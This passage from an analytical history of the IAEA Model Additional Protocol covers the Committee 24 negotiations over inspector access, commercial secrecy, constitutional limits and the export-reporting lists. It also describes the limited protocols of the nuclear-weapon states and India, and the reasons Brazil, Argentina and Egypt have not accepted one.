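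Other Part 1 measures depended more on states' willingness to respond. In December 1995 the Secretariat sent a questionnaire to 59 states and two regional bodies about their accounting systems and asked for replies by the end of February. By the end of July it had received 25 replies. The Secretariat considered itself legally entitled to the information, but the slow response shows that claiming an implied power is of limited use without a practical way to enforce it.

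The Secretariat also promised that the programme would eventually pay for itself. It expected both parts to cost $5.3 million in 1997 and $6.5 million in 1998, and hoped to recover the expense later through remote monitoring and fewer routine inspections. The former official called the promise of cost neutrality a political decision that "could not be very well defended".

### What the Secretariat dropped

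Some proposals were dropped before treaty negotiations began in July 1996. The draft Expanded Declaration in GOV/2784 had included information on commercial, industrial and military activities near nuclear sites, which could have helped with the problem at Tuwaitha, where secret work had gone on beside inspected buildings. Three months later, GOV/2807 omitted this item. Rosenthal and colleagues found no comment on it at the March Board meeting, so the Secretariat may have withdrawn it in response to private objections, or because it expected some. GOV/2807 also dropped descriptions of nuclear research at universities and an explicit plan to trace possible routes to a weapon using data on equipment with both nuclear and other uses.

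Reporting on dual-use equipment returned in an informal draft in November 1995, but the formal text of 1996 did not generally require it and covered only a few dual-use materials. The former official told PNNL that western European governments had led the opposition. They thought reporting by individual states would conflict with the free movement of goods inside the EU, and they feared that the list of items to report would keep growing. He still considered the omission "a big hole".

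The Secretariat also gave up seeking the right to interview individuals because it could not find wording that avoided conflict with national constitutions. Experience in Iraq and South Africa had shown in any case that access to people depended mainly on whether the government cooperated.

In 1995 Blix set aside a further group of proposals because they might have reopened settled agreements and put the new measures at risk. These proposals would have corrected the agency's own past practices, such as accepting opening inventories that left out some early-stage uranium and exempting states with little nuclear material from most procedures. The official later regretted the decision to set these proposals aside and said he would have addressed the gaps explicitly.

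## How Committee 24 negotiated the Model Additional Protocol

The Part 2 measures needed a legal text that governments could sign. In 1995 the Secretariat was willing to let each state choose the form, such as a protocol, an exchange of letters or an extension of the Subsidiary Arrangements. The European Union wanted identical, legally binding terms for all the states concerned, and governments eventually agreed on a single model. On 14 June 1996 the Board set up Committee 24 to draft it. The committee's text became the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540. If a state with a comprehensive agreement concludes a protocol, it must accept all the measures in the model.

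### From the Secretariat's draft to the chairman's

Committee 24 was open to every IAEA member, not only the 35 on the Board, and it worked by consensus. Representatives of 61 states attended each of the first three sessions, according to the IAEA's report to the 1997 General Conference. Johan van Ebbenhorst Tengbergen of the Netherlands was the first chairman, and Peter Walker of Canada had taken over by January 1997.

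Governments gave the draft a first reading at a three-day session in July 1996. In October they went through the changes they had since proposed in writing. In January 1997 the committee held 26 meetings in two weeks, seven of them in the evening. It agreed on the text on 3 April, nine months after it first met. Committee 22 had needed about as long to write INFCIRC/153.

The protocol went through six complete drafts. The Secretariat wrote the first three, in November 1995, February 1996 and May 1996, and the committee started from the May version. After the October session the chairman replaced it with a "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on. Square brackets marked the disputed wording. He also wrote the last two drafts, in January and February 1997. The chairman, a diplomat who needed language that nobody would block, thus took over control of the wording from the officials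 who would use the new powers.

The chairman could also move a dispute out of the text. Germany and Belgium wanted to describe the protocol as "an integral part" of the safeguards agreement, while Britain, France and several others preferred "additional and supplementary". The Secretariat said both phrases would have the same legal effect. The United States suspected that the real issue was how EU states would divide responsibilities with Euratom, the European body that runs its own nuclear inspections. The chairman left out both phrases, and the committee attached the Secretariat's interpretation to its report, with a statement that the protocol did not prejudge the European arrangements.

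On 15 May 1997 the Board approved the model without change at a special session.

### What governments wanted

*The IAEA's Safeguards Programme '93+2'* (van Moyland, 1996) reports that Germany and Japan resisted the proposals most. Van Moyland worked at VERTIC, a British research organisation that studies treaty verification, and wrote the paper between the October and January sessions. Belgium, Spain and later South Korea also had reservations. All five countries had nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan already received many routine inspections. The protocol would add duties for companies and laboratories that had never dealt with inspectors, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states might escape those duties.

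These governments also stood to gain if better detection of secret plants allowed fewer inspections of declared ones. Japan in particular advocated savings, and Germany told the Board in May 1997 that the agency should offset the new measures with less "mechanistic counting of sheer numbers". But the protocol does not commit the agency to reducing routine inspections, so states with large nuclear industries accepted definite new duties in return for savings that the Secretariat might deliver later.

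Developing countries worried that inspections would take money from the agency's other main task, helping members use nuclear technology. India feared for the future of this "promotional" work. Tunisia supported the protocol but wanted no cut in technical co-operation and no higher contributions from states without nuclear weapons or nuclear facilities. Iran thought the text should have emphasized the right to peaceful nuclear technology more. Under the preamble, the agency is to avoid hampering economic and technological development or international co-operation, but the protocol guarantees no funds for technical assistance.

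The United States wanted the widest practical access to undeclared activities. President Clinton publicly called the reform "the most dramatic strengthening of nuclear inspections in the last quarter-century" in a statement reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *New IAEA Safeguards Protocol* (1997). He also reportedly telephoned the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, to win his support. The committee's official records leave out private contacts, so they would not include such a call, and its effect on German policy is unconfirmed.

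### When inspectors may ask for access

The hardest question was on what grounds inspectors could visit a place under the new right of complementary access. The Secretariat's drafts listed the places but mostly gave no grounds for visiting them. Japan, Brazil, Egypt, Argentina, Belgium and Cuba wanted to allow visits only when the agency had to resolve a question about a state's declaration or an inconsistency in it. Brazil at one stage wanted the inconsistency to be "significant". Narrower grounds would mean fewer visits to private companies.

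Australia, supported by Greece, Sweden, New Zealand and Denmark, answered that inspectors also needed access to confirm that a state's declared programme fitted its stocks of nuclear material and its capacity to produce more. The Secretariat said it had no history of abusing its rights and that the Board could stop it if it did.

Van Moyland raised a more basic objection to the restrictive proposal. If the agency had to name a problem before every visit to a place without nuclear material, each visit would resemble a special inspection, because it would imply suspicion and the host could delay it by disputing the reason. She argued that visits had to be routine, even if the budget kept them infrequent, so that nobody would take one as an accusation.

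In October 1996 the chairman proposed a compromise based on whether the state had declared nuclear material at a place. Where it had, inspectors could seek access to check that nothing undeclared was there. Elsewhere, they could seek access only if there was a question or inconsistency. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that delegations accepted this division partly because governments already regulated the places with nuclear material, whereas most of the others were in the private sector.

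In January, Germany proposed wording close to the final text. It suggested that inspectors choose places with nuclear material "on a selective basis, such as random sampling". The United States objected to the reference to random sampling because it contradicted the idea of selection. An inspector who noticed an unexplained building would want to visit that building, not wait for a draw. The committee kept "selective" and dropped "random". The resulting rules are as follows:

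| Place | Grounds for access | If the state cannot provide access |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site, and other declared places with nuclear material | To assure the absence of undeclared material and activities | No alternative |
| Decommissioned facilities | To confirm that they remain out of use | No alternative |
| Declared places without nuclear material, such as some laboratories and workshops | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means |
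| Any other place the agency names | To resolve a question or inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | Every reasonable effort at adjacent places or by other means |

These rules solved much of the problem of the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. Under the protocol a state must describe every building on a nuclear site and supply a map, and inspectors may ask to enter any of the buildings without first finding an error in the declaration. But the state draws the boundary of the site, within limits set by the protocol's definition. The agency can ask about the work in a building just outside the boundary if it thinks that work might be connected with the site, but it can seek access only if there is a question or inconsistency.

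Some states tried to limit the agency's questions to the correctness of a declaration, but the final text also covers its completeness, so the agency can ask about something a government left out. The committee could not agree on definitions of "question" and "inconsistency". It rejected Brazil's proposal to add the word "significant" so that a state could not refuse a visit by calling an inconsistency minor. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the record that the Secretariat decides whether a question exists, after consulting the state where practical.

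In return, the cautious states obtained a general rule that the agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" seek to verify the new declarations. Many governments thought the Secretariat counted nuclear material by rote, without judging whether each check was useful, and they did not want this practice to spread. The protocol defines neither word, and the records show that some delegations did not understand the difference. The rule probably prohibits checking every entry in a declaration the way inspectors check material accounts, but it leaves the Secretariat much discretion over where to send inspectors.

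The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, including its reasons. If inspectors are already visiting a site, they need give only two hours' notice for another building there, or less in exceptional cases. The state can send an escort, provided the escort does not delay the inspectors. The state must also have a chance to answer a question or explain an inconsistency before the agency requests access, unless waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit. This helps honest states clear up clerical errors, but without the exception it could also warn a dishonest state before inspectors arrive.

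### Managed access and commercial secrets

Industry mainly feared that inspectors would see, and perhaps leak, designs and processes that competitors would pay for. The draft of February 1996 included managed access, a method that SAGSI had proposed borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state could arrange a visit in a way that protected safety or commercially sensitive information, for example by covering a machine with a sheet or forbidding cameras in a workshop.

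Under the same draft, these arrangements could not prevent the agency from determining whether undeclared nuclear material or activities were present. Only Brazil asked the committee to remove this condition. The final article added two more reasons for managed access, which were to protect nuclear material physically and to prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons. It also kept the condition, so managed access may not stop the agency from doing what is needed to provide "credible assurance" about the place or to resolve its question.

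A company that assembles centrifuges by a secret method could cover the rotors to hide their dimensions while inspectors took swipe samples from the floor and checked production records. The arrangement would break the rule if the covers kept inspectors from telling whether the hall also contained an enrichment line. The protocol does not say who decides whether the covers hide too much. It has no dispute procedure of its own and relies on the one in the safeguards agreement.

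States can tell the agency in advance where they may want managed access, and can use it before agreeing on detailed procedures. The protocol also requires the agency to keep a "stringent regime" for confidential information, which the Board must approve and periodically review. The Secretariat submitted one in March 1997, and the Board generally endorsed it but asked for improvements. Many members wanted a group of experts to advise on the improvements.

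Van Moyland dismissed the broader objection to intrusion. She noted that the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed challenge inspections anywhere, and she found it hard to believe that customs, tax and safety inspectors had no intrusive powers of their own. The comparison fairly answers the claim that companies could not tolerate inspections, but it is less persuasive on commercial secrets, because foreign inspectors may come from countries with competing industries.

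### Constitutional limits and "every reasonable effort"

INFCIRC/153 has no exceptions for national constitutions, since it mostly concerns an industry that governments already regulate closely. But the protocol would cover private laboratories and factories that a government might have no legal power to question or search. Germany argued that inspecting them would conflict with its constitutional rules on searches of private property. According to van Moyland, this was why an earlier plan for access to buildings near nuclear facilities was dropped.

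In July 1996 Germany proposed making the duty to provide information subject to the laws in force in each state, and Belgium suggested similar wording. The Secretariat replied that this would give a state "carte blanche" to neutralise the protocol by passing a law. At the October session it added that a state joining a treaty undertakes to bring its laws into line with the treaty, and cannot later use those laws to excuse a breach.

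The committee resolved the dispute by separating government activities from private ones. The Secretariat had first proposed that states provide information, "to the extent known" to them, on all nuclear fuel cycle research that did not involve nuclear material. Germany objected that many independent bodies in industry and science did such work without a licence or registration. Under the final text, a state must report all such research that it funds, authorises or controls, including research abroad. It must report private research only on the most sensitive subjects: enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain highly radioactive wastes. For this private research, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information.

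Japan had proposed that phrase for private research, and Britain proposed it for access to places without nuclear material. It requires a government to try, but not to succeed. If a company lawfully refuses to admit inspectors, the state must still try to satisfy the agency without delay, perhaps with records or with samples taken outside the fence. A government acting in good faith can usually meet this duty, but one acting in bad faith can use the company's refusal as an excuse. The agency could still report the unanswered question to the Board.

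Germany changed its position once private research had its own category. In January 1997, Algeria asked to make the remaining duties subject to national legislation, and Germany replied that most countries would have to adapt their laws to the protocol, "not the other way around".

Egypt, supported by Chile, Syria, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Algeria, still wanted the preamble to mention each state's constitutional obligations and "the demands of sovereignty". A larger group, including the United States, Germany, France and South Africa, wanted the paragraph removed. They argued that the committee had already taken full account of constitutions and that a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts a treaty. The chairman took out the paragraph. The preamble instead requires the agency to respect "the rights of individuals", a phrase that Germany proposed and that does not release a state from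 any specific duty.

### Environmental sampling beyond declared sites

The Secretariat's early drafts of the protocol would have allowed environmental sampling almost anywhere in a country, rather than only at places already open to inspectors. This alarmed many delegations, but it was the most direct response to the secret plants Iraq had built far from its declared facilities. The United States warned that the agency would be "fighting the last war" if it could deal only with declared nuclear sites.

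The committee kept the broad range of places inspectors could visit but limited what they could do there. To resolve a question or inconsistency, the agency may name any location and ask to take samples of air, water, soil, vegetation or surface dust there. If the results do not settle the matter, inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors. Further steps need the state's agreement. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or by other means.

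For example, if satellite images showed an unexplained industrial hall with a heavy power supply, inspectors could ask for swipe samples from inside. If the country's constitution made this difficult, the government might offer samples from the drains and soil outside. These could reveal enrichment, but a clean result would be less convincing than one from inside the building.

In wide-area sampling, the agency collects samples from many points across a region rather than starting from one suspected building. The protocol requires states to give the agency access to sampling locations, but only after the Board has approved the technique and its procedures and the agency has then consulted the state. Governments thus postponed the argument about cost and intrusion without ruling out the technique.

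A similar requirement applies to other new methods. During complementary access to sites and declared locations, inspectors can use a method outside the protocol's list only if it has been proven feasible, as under INFCIRC/153, the Board has agreed to it, and the Agency has consulted the state. So although the protocol let inspectors go to more places, it gave the Secretariat less freedom to change what they did there.

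### The lists of equipment

The protocol uses two lists to cover the kinds of undeclared workshops and unreported equipment sales that had helped Iraq. Annex I lists 15 activities, and a state must report the scale of operations at each place that carries out any of them. The activities include making centrifuge rotor tubes, nuclear-grade graphite and heavy water, and building hot cells above a certain size. This requirement partly restored the reporting of domestic production that Blix had dropped in 1992.

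Annex II, which covers trade, is the list of equipment and non-nuclear material that the Board had adopted in February 1993 for the voluntary reporting scheme, as later amended. States now had to report every export of a listed item within 60 days of the end of the quarter. If a company shipped rotor tubes on 2 January, its government would have until 30 May to report them. Importing states had to confirm a delivery only if the agency asked. Diamond, in *IAEA Approves '93+2' Protocol; Awaits Adoption by Member-States*, wrote that states would have to report "all trade" in the listed items, but the final text requires routine reports only of exports.

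A list that members had adopted in 1993 only for convenience thus became part of a binding legal instrument, though the committee gave the Board a simplified way to amend both annexes.

Annex II lists some equipment whose manufacture is not on Annex I. A state must report exporting a reactor pressure vessel, for example, but has no duty under Annex I to report making one. The same is true of equipment for converting uranium into the forms used for fuel and enrichment. A country that makes such equipment for its own secret plant therefore does not have to report the factory under Annex I.

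Dual-use goods are a larger gap. Most of the equipment on Annex II qualifies only if it is "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. A machine that can shape metal into rotor tubes but also makes parts for other industries falls outside this wording. The annex notes this difficulty for uranium conversion, where items not individually made for the purpose "can be assembled into systems" that are. The Secretariat had given up general reporting on dual-use equipment before the committee met.

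States also disagreed over whether to list tritium, beryllium and boron-10. Tritium can increase the power of a nuclear weapon, beryllium reflects neutrons back into its core, and boron-10 absorbs neutrons. All three also have civilian uses, and ordinary safeguards do not cover them because they contain no uranium, plutonium or thorium. Supporters of listing them could argue that secret purchases might reveal work on a weapon even before any nuclear material was missing, while opponents could reply that reporting would burden many unrelated businesses.

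None of the three appears among the activities in Annex I. Instead, the committee reported to the Board that "a number of delegations" wanted greater transparency about non-nuclear materials and items not on the list. This recorded the objection but did not require anyone to report shipments of beryllium.

The protocol would make it riskier for a country trying to repeat Iraq's centrifuge programme to buy finished rotor tubes or run a workshop that made them. But buying general-purpose machines and metal would carry no new reporting risk. The agency could learn of those purchases from intelligence, news reports or information volunteered by suppliers, and then use its new powers to ask questions. So its knowledge of the earliest stages of a weapons programme would still depend on what governments chose to share.

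### Why the committee reached agreement

In the most detailed explanation, Rosenthal and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory consider it "safe to say" that the Board could not have reached a consensus if the five nuclear-weapon states had not promised to apply some of the new measures themselves. In January 1997 the chairman announced that these states would set out their commitments before the Board decided. According to the study, acceptance of the protocol by countries such as Germany and Japan was linked to those commitments.

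An office of the US Department of Energy paid for this history, and the United States made the broadest offer of the five, so an explanation that treats such offers as decisive needs checking against other sources. The committee's report supports it, stating that participating states considered the chairman's announcement when they agreed to submit the text. Before the January session, Van Moyland expected the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons to be a prominent issue there. At the Board meeting in May, Belgium and Argentina said that the American offer would make it easier for other countries to accept the protocol. Diamond, writing for the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, reported that the five states also wanted to show that they were not seeking a commercial advantage.

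This is good evidence that the promises were necessary, but they were not the only reason for agreement. Egypt also wanted commitments from the states outside the NPT. It did not get them, but told the Board that it had decided not to obstruct approval. Promises from the nuclear-weapon states would not have answered Germany's constitutional objection or protected Japanese companies' secrets, but changes to the text did. Germany reversed its position on national law after the decision to put private research in a separate category, which suggests that the concessions in the text also mattered.

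The nuclear-weapon states held their consultations between the October and January sessions, while delegations were considering the chairman's first compromise text. The committee settled most of the remaining disputes by the end of January, but the overlap makes it hard to say whether the consultations or the text mattered more. Rosenthal and colleagues work from summary records that omit the many private negotiations, so their study can show when a government changed its public position more reliably than why.

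A related Brookhaven paper, *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, attributes the speed of the talks to the relatively complete draft the committee started with. This is plausible, since Committee 24 did not have to invent the protocol's main elements. But the Secretariat had spent three years consulting governments and had removed several of the proposals most likely to cause trouble, so part of the time saved in the committee came from starting with a weaker text. The draft contained almost nothing on the grounds for access, the most contested subject, and the committee had to write that rule itself.

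The Brookhaven history is also more careful than some American statements made at the time. Rosenthal and colleagues set out the limits on access, including those the United States had opposed. The committee had rejected random selection, and at a suspicious site that the state had not declared, inspectors could begin only with environmental samples and might have to accept an alternative location. Yet Peterson (1997), in *Strengthened IAEA Safeguards System Approved*, a summary from the US mission to the IAEA, claimed that the agency had won the right to make "random short notice inspections at all nuclear and nuclear-related locations", and Clinton said that states would be "allowing inspections at all suspicious sites".

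## Who has to accept the protocol: nuclear-weapon states, states outside the NPT and states that refuse

The Secretariat designed the protocol for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Before taking on the protocol's obligations, these states wanted to know what the nuclear-weapon states and the states outside the NPT would accept in return.

### The demand for an equal burden

Inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states have little value for detecting secret weapons programmes, because a government that may keep nuclear weapons under the NPT has no need to hide a plant that makes material for them. Russia also told Committee 24 that monitoring the vast number of facilities in these countries would be tremendously expensive.

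The argument for including nuclear-weapon states was mainly about fairness and trade. If the protocol exempted them, a German company that made centrifuge parts would have to report its output and might have to admit inspectors, while an American or French competitor would not. States without nuclear weapons had raised the same complaint when they negotiated the NPT, and the nuclear-weapon states had answered it with the voluntary offer agreements.

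In July 1996, Spain added a technical reason why every state with a safeguards agreement should apply whichever measures were relevant to it. Its representative accepted that, by definition, inspectors could expect to find clandestine activities only in states with comprehensive agreements, but argued that the agency needed help from other countries to find them. For example, if a French company sells reactor components abroad, the agency can compare France's export report with the buyer's declaration.

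Egypt went further and proposed a paragraph in the preamble under which safeguards, including the protocol, would apply "in a universal and non-discriminatory manner". The idea was popular, but Rosenthal and colleagues note that speakers often did not make clear whether they wanted India, Israel and Pakistan to accept the whole protocol one day or only to choose the measures that suited their existing agreements, which would have been a much smaller commitment.

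India rejected both versions. It had told the Board in March 1995 that it had no comprehensive agreement and could not accept any suggestion that the new measures might later extend to other kinds of agreement. In October 1996 the five nuclear-weapon states sided with India on one point, arguing that the protocol's title should mention only comprehensive agreements. Most other governments wanted a title that fitted any agreement. By January 1997 most of the five had decided to accept some of the measures, and Britain and Russia supported the broader title. Only Cuba, India and Pakistan still had reservations about it.

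Belgium found a way to put the compromise into the text in October 1996, when it proposed a foreword that would treat the groups of states differently. Each nuclear-weapon state would identify the measures it could apply without undermining Article I of the NPT, which forbids these states to help others acquire nuclear weapons. This limit was convenient for them, but it also had a real purpose, because foreign inspectors could learn weapon secrets at a military site. States with item-specific agreements would choose measures according to their own policies. China and India opposed the proposal, and Brazil objected that it let some states pick and choose.

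In January 1997 the chairman announced that the five nuclear-weapon states would declare their positions before the Board voted on the protocol. He added that both groups of states should make their commitments with "a certain degree of parallelism". He then moved the title, foreword and preamble to the end of the agenda to leave time for private talks. Japan and Germany later told the committee that the reference to parallelism was very important to them.

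### The three-part foreword

Britain drafted the passage on the nuclear-weapon states after consulting the other four, and the United States warned that it was the most all five could accept. Australia wanted each of them to consult the agency before choosing its measures, so that inspectors could say which would be most useful. China and Russia objected, and the chairman removed that wording. Australia secured a reference to "efficiency" against China's wishes. The reference covered practical matters, such as visas for inspectors, that make safeguards cheaper to run everywhere.

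Under the final foreword, the Board asks the Director General to do three different things:

- With states that have comprehensive agreements, he is to use the model as the standard, and their protocols must contain all of its measures.
- With nuclear-weapon states, he is to negotiate protocols or other binding agreements containing the measures that each state has itself identified as useful and consistent with Article I.
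- With other states, he is to negotiate protocols if they are "prepared to accept" some of the measures.

Egypt, Syria and Jordan wanted to delete "that are prepared" because the phrase made the third category entirely voluntary. India wanted to delete the whole sentence, but if the sentence had to stay, India preferred to keep the phrase because it made the sentence harmless. The phrase stayed in the text. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, about three quarters of what Cuba, India and Pakistan said in the committee concerned their objection to being covered at all. The committee's report to the Board recorded that all the participating states with only item-specific agreements believed the protocol did not apply to them, and that some other delegations had called on them to negotiate one anyway.

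The foreword gave non-nuclear-weapon states a text that named every group of states, but it bound only the non-nuclear-weapon states to the full list of measures. It also set no date by which the nuclear-weapon states had to act, and "parallelism" was only loosely followed in practice. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), a list of every protocol and its dates, shows that Japan's entered into force in December 1999 and the American one in January 2009. Japan was therefore bound by the full list for nine years before the United States had any legal duty under its protocol. France's non-nuclear neighbours in the EU fared better, because their protocols took effect on the same day as France's in 2004.

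### What the five nuclear-weapon states accepted

Each of the five told the Board on 15 May 1997 which measures it would accept. Their offers, and the protocols that followed, differ widely:

| State | Signed | In force | Scope | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | December 1998 | March 2002 | Activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states | No complementary access in the 1997 offer |
| France | September 1998 | April 2004 | Mostly activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states, with some access | No general access to nuclear sites; purely domestic work may stay outside |
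| Russia | March 2000 | October 2007 | Activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states | No complementary access in the 1997 offer |
| United States | June 1998 | January 2009 | All measures in the model | Anything of "direct national security significance" |
| United Kingdom | June 2018, replacing a protocol of 1998 | December 2020 | In the 1998 text, much the same as France | In the 1998 text, much the same as France |

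Britain needed a new protocol because Euratom was a party to the first one and Britain was leaving Euratom along with the EU.

*Progress on Protocols* (van Moyland, 1998) gives the fullest early comparison of the French, British and American texts as the Board approved them. The United States started from the complete model and added an exclusion. Under Article 1 of its protocol, the agency gets no information or access that would touch on matters of direct national security significance. The American text also stresses the right to use managed access for security reasons. If the United States can decide for itself what counts as national security, the exclusion could be as broad as the obligations it accepted. Van Moyland found it hard to tell how broad or deep the inspections would be in practice, because that depends on how often the United States uses the exclusion.

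France and Britain started with no obligations and added particular duties, mostly where their work involved a country without nuclear weapons. France would report a fuel process that a French laboratory developed with a Japanese partner, but might not have to report the same work if the laboratory did it alone for a French reactor. Both countries also left out the rule that inspectors may ask to go anywhere on a nuclear site, because some of their civilian and military facilities are on the same site.

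The French and British protocols require more than the model in a few respects. Both countries must report joint research with non-nuclear-weapon states whether or not it uses nuclear material, which Britain had not offered to do in May 1997. France also reports imports and exports connected with the Annex I activities, including hot cells and spent-fuel flasks, which the model's trade list omits. These additions help the agency follow equipment and knowledge to places where a secret programme would matter.

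They did not satisfy the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states, which told Britain and France, the two European nuclear powers in van Moyland's account, that the division of burdens was unfair. Those states were right on the commercial point, because a British manufacturer supplying only British reactors could still avoid the reports that a Belgian one had to make.

Russia and China offered the least. Both limited their measures to links with non-nuclear-weapon states, as France and Britain largely did, but they also left out complementary access, so the agency could receive their reports but would have no new right to visit sites to check them.

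Few inspections take place in these countries even where the agency has access. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at ten selected facilities across all five countries, according to a table that JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, compiled from the IAEA's annual statement. Worldwide, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025 at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, which cited that year's statement. The ten facilities are open under the voluntary offer agreements, so the figure does not count any visits under the protocols. But it shows that the Secretariat spends little on inspections in these countries when it has a choice.

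That is a sensible use of a limited budget, since inspecting a French plant cannot reveal a new nuclear-weapon state. It also means that the five nuclear-weapon states never took on a burden close to equal. The states without nuclear weapons gained export information and a political gesture. The gesture was enough to secure their agreement in 1997, but it has given the states that still refuse the protocol something to complain about.

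### India's protocol

India insisted throughout the negotiations that the protocol did not concern it, and repeated this to the Board in May 1997. But the Board approved an additional protocol for India on 3 March 2009. India signed it on 15 May 2009, and it entered into force on 25 July 2014.

The legal argument had not changed, but India now wanted to buy reactors and uranium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had long refused most nuclear exports to countries without comprehensive safeguards. In September 2008, after the United States campaigned for it, the group made an exception for India. In return, India made commitments that included separating its civilian facilities from its military ones, placing more of the civilian ones under safeguards and concluding an Additional Protocol.

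India's additional protocol requires much less than the Model Additional Protocol. India agreed to report nuclear exports and to simplify procedures such as approving inspectors and issuing their visas. It did not agree to complementary access, or to the broad declarations about research, mining and manufacturing that states with comprehensive agreements must make. The protocol supplements an agreement covering the civilian facilities that India has placed under safeguards, so it does not help the agency judge what happens elsewhere in the country.

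A fair defence of accepting so little from India is that it openly has nuclear weapons, so the agency has no undeclared weapons programme to discover there. Export reports are useful for the reason Spain gave in 1996, which is that a buyer elsewhere may have something to hide. The drawback is that India gained access to the nuclear market with a short list of duties, whereas an NPT member that signs a protocol must accept every measure in the model.

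Israel told the Board in 1997 that the protocol was not relevant to it, but that it would look for measures that might be relevant. Neither Israel nor Pakistan had a protocol at the end of 2024, and no one has offered either of them a deal like India's.

### Which states have joined and which have not

In June 2025, 138 of the 144 states with a protocol in force had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India. At the end of 2025, 182 states had comprehensive agreements, and still only 138 of them had a protocol in force, leaving 44 without one.

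Most of these 44 have little or no nuclear material. In March 2009, Rosenthal and colleagues counted only six non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT that had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico brought one into force in 2011. The other five still had none in force at the end of 2024, although they had not all behaved alike:

- Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not even submitted a protocol to the Board.
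- Algeria obtained the Board's approval in 2004, signed in 2018 and had not completed the process.
- Iran signed in December 2003 and never ratified. It applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016, under the nuclear deal, until February 2021.

Some other countries without a protocol in force matter because of their nuclear activities or plans. Belarus signed a protocol in 2005 and later started up two power reactors without bringing the protocol into force. Syria, which the agency suspects of having built a secret reactor, has no protocol, and neither does Saudi Arabia, which wants nuclear power, or North Korea, which says it has left the NPT.

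The agency concludes that all nuclear material in a state has remained in peaceful use only if the state has a protocol. For 2025, it reached that conclusion for 75 of the 138 states with a protocol and was still assessing the other 63 for undeclared material and activities. For the 32 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, it concluded only that their declared material had remained in peaceful use.

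### Why Brazil, Argentina and Egypt refuse

Brazil's best-known reason for refusing the protocol concerns disarmament. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out accepting additions to the NPT that would widen the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress in giving up their arsenals. In Brazil's view, non-nuclear-weapon states have already kept their side of the treaty and should not take on more obligations before the nuclear-weapon states meet theirs.

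Van Moyland had suggested the opposite tactic in 1998. She argued that if all non-nuclear-weapon states had protocols by the NPT review conference of 2000, they would be in a strong position to press the nuclear-weapon states to disarm. Neither approach has had much effect. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. At the NPT review conference that spring, negotiators removed from the draft a direct call for talks on a successor, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), and then failed to adopt even the weaker text. Brazil can fairly claim that signing has not brought about disarmament, but neither has its own refusal, which also leaves the agency with less information about Brazil.

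Brazil and Argentina also point to their regional inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which they set up in 1991 after ending a long nuclear rivalry. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, alongside the IAEA. Supporters of the arrangement think these mutual inspections build more trust than another set of rules written for countries whose neighbours don't inspect them. Argentina has generally been less hostile to the protocol than Brazil, but it has been reluctant to accept it alone and unsettle a partnership that depends on equal treatment.

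ABACC gives Brazil and Argentina an unusually good view of each other's nuclear programmes. But it mainly tracks declared nuclear material, so it does not replace reports on centrifuge workshops or access to unexplained buildings. The EU's experience also weakens the claim that a regional inspectorate makes a protocol unnecessary. Thirteen EU states already had Euratom inspectors when they negotiated a single joint protocol in 1998. As van Moyland described, Euratom took responsibility for the new information on nuclear material, while governments themselves reported on equipment, trade and research. Euratom staff could accompany IAEA inspectors where nuclear material was involved. Brazil and Argentina could divide the work with ABACC in a similar way.

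Brazil and Argentina have had less reason to accept an Additional Protocol since 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules for exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. Buyers normally need a protocol under these rules, but the group accepts a regional arrangement such as ABACC until they have one. This exception removed one of the main commercial penalties for not having a protocol.

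Brazil's third concern is secrecy, as officials fear that wider access would expose valuable technology. Brazil enriches uranium at Resende with centrifuges of its own design, and in 2004 it quarrelled with the agency over screens that hid them from inspectors. Its navy is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine. The protocol's rules on managed access are meant to protect sensitive technology, and the agency and Brazil settled the Resende dispute without giving inspectors a full view of the centrifuges. The submarine programme is harder to accommodate because the navy has military as well as commercial secrets, and the protocol does not list ordinary military secrecy among its grounds for managed access.

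Egypt objects because Israel remains outside the NPT and has facilities that no inspector visits. Egyptian governments have long declined to take on further non-proliferation duties while this continues. Egypt made the same argument in Committee 24, where it asked for universal application and lost. It still makes the argument at the General Conference. In September 2026 the conference adopted an Egyptian resolution seeking safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East "without exception", according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026), which cited the Egyptian foreign ministry.

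Several of Egypt's neighbours share its view of Israel but have accepted protocols: Jordan in 1998, Kuwait in 2003, Libya in 2006, the United Arab Emirates in 2010 and Iraq in 2012. Their example suggests that Israel's position alone does not stop an Arab government from accepting a protocol. Egypt, though, has led the campaign for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, and by signing it would give up one of the few things it can withhold. It is doubtful how much leverage this gives Egypt, since Israel has shown no sign in nearly three decades of changing its policy to obtain an Egyptian signature.

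### Voluntary measure or expected standard

All three governments argue that no state has to sign the protocol. This is hard to dispute in law, because the protocol is a separate agreement and the Board's approval of the model text in 1997 could not commit a government to conclude one.

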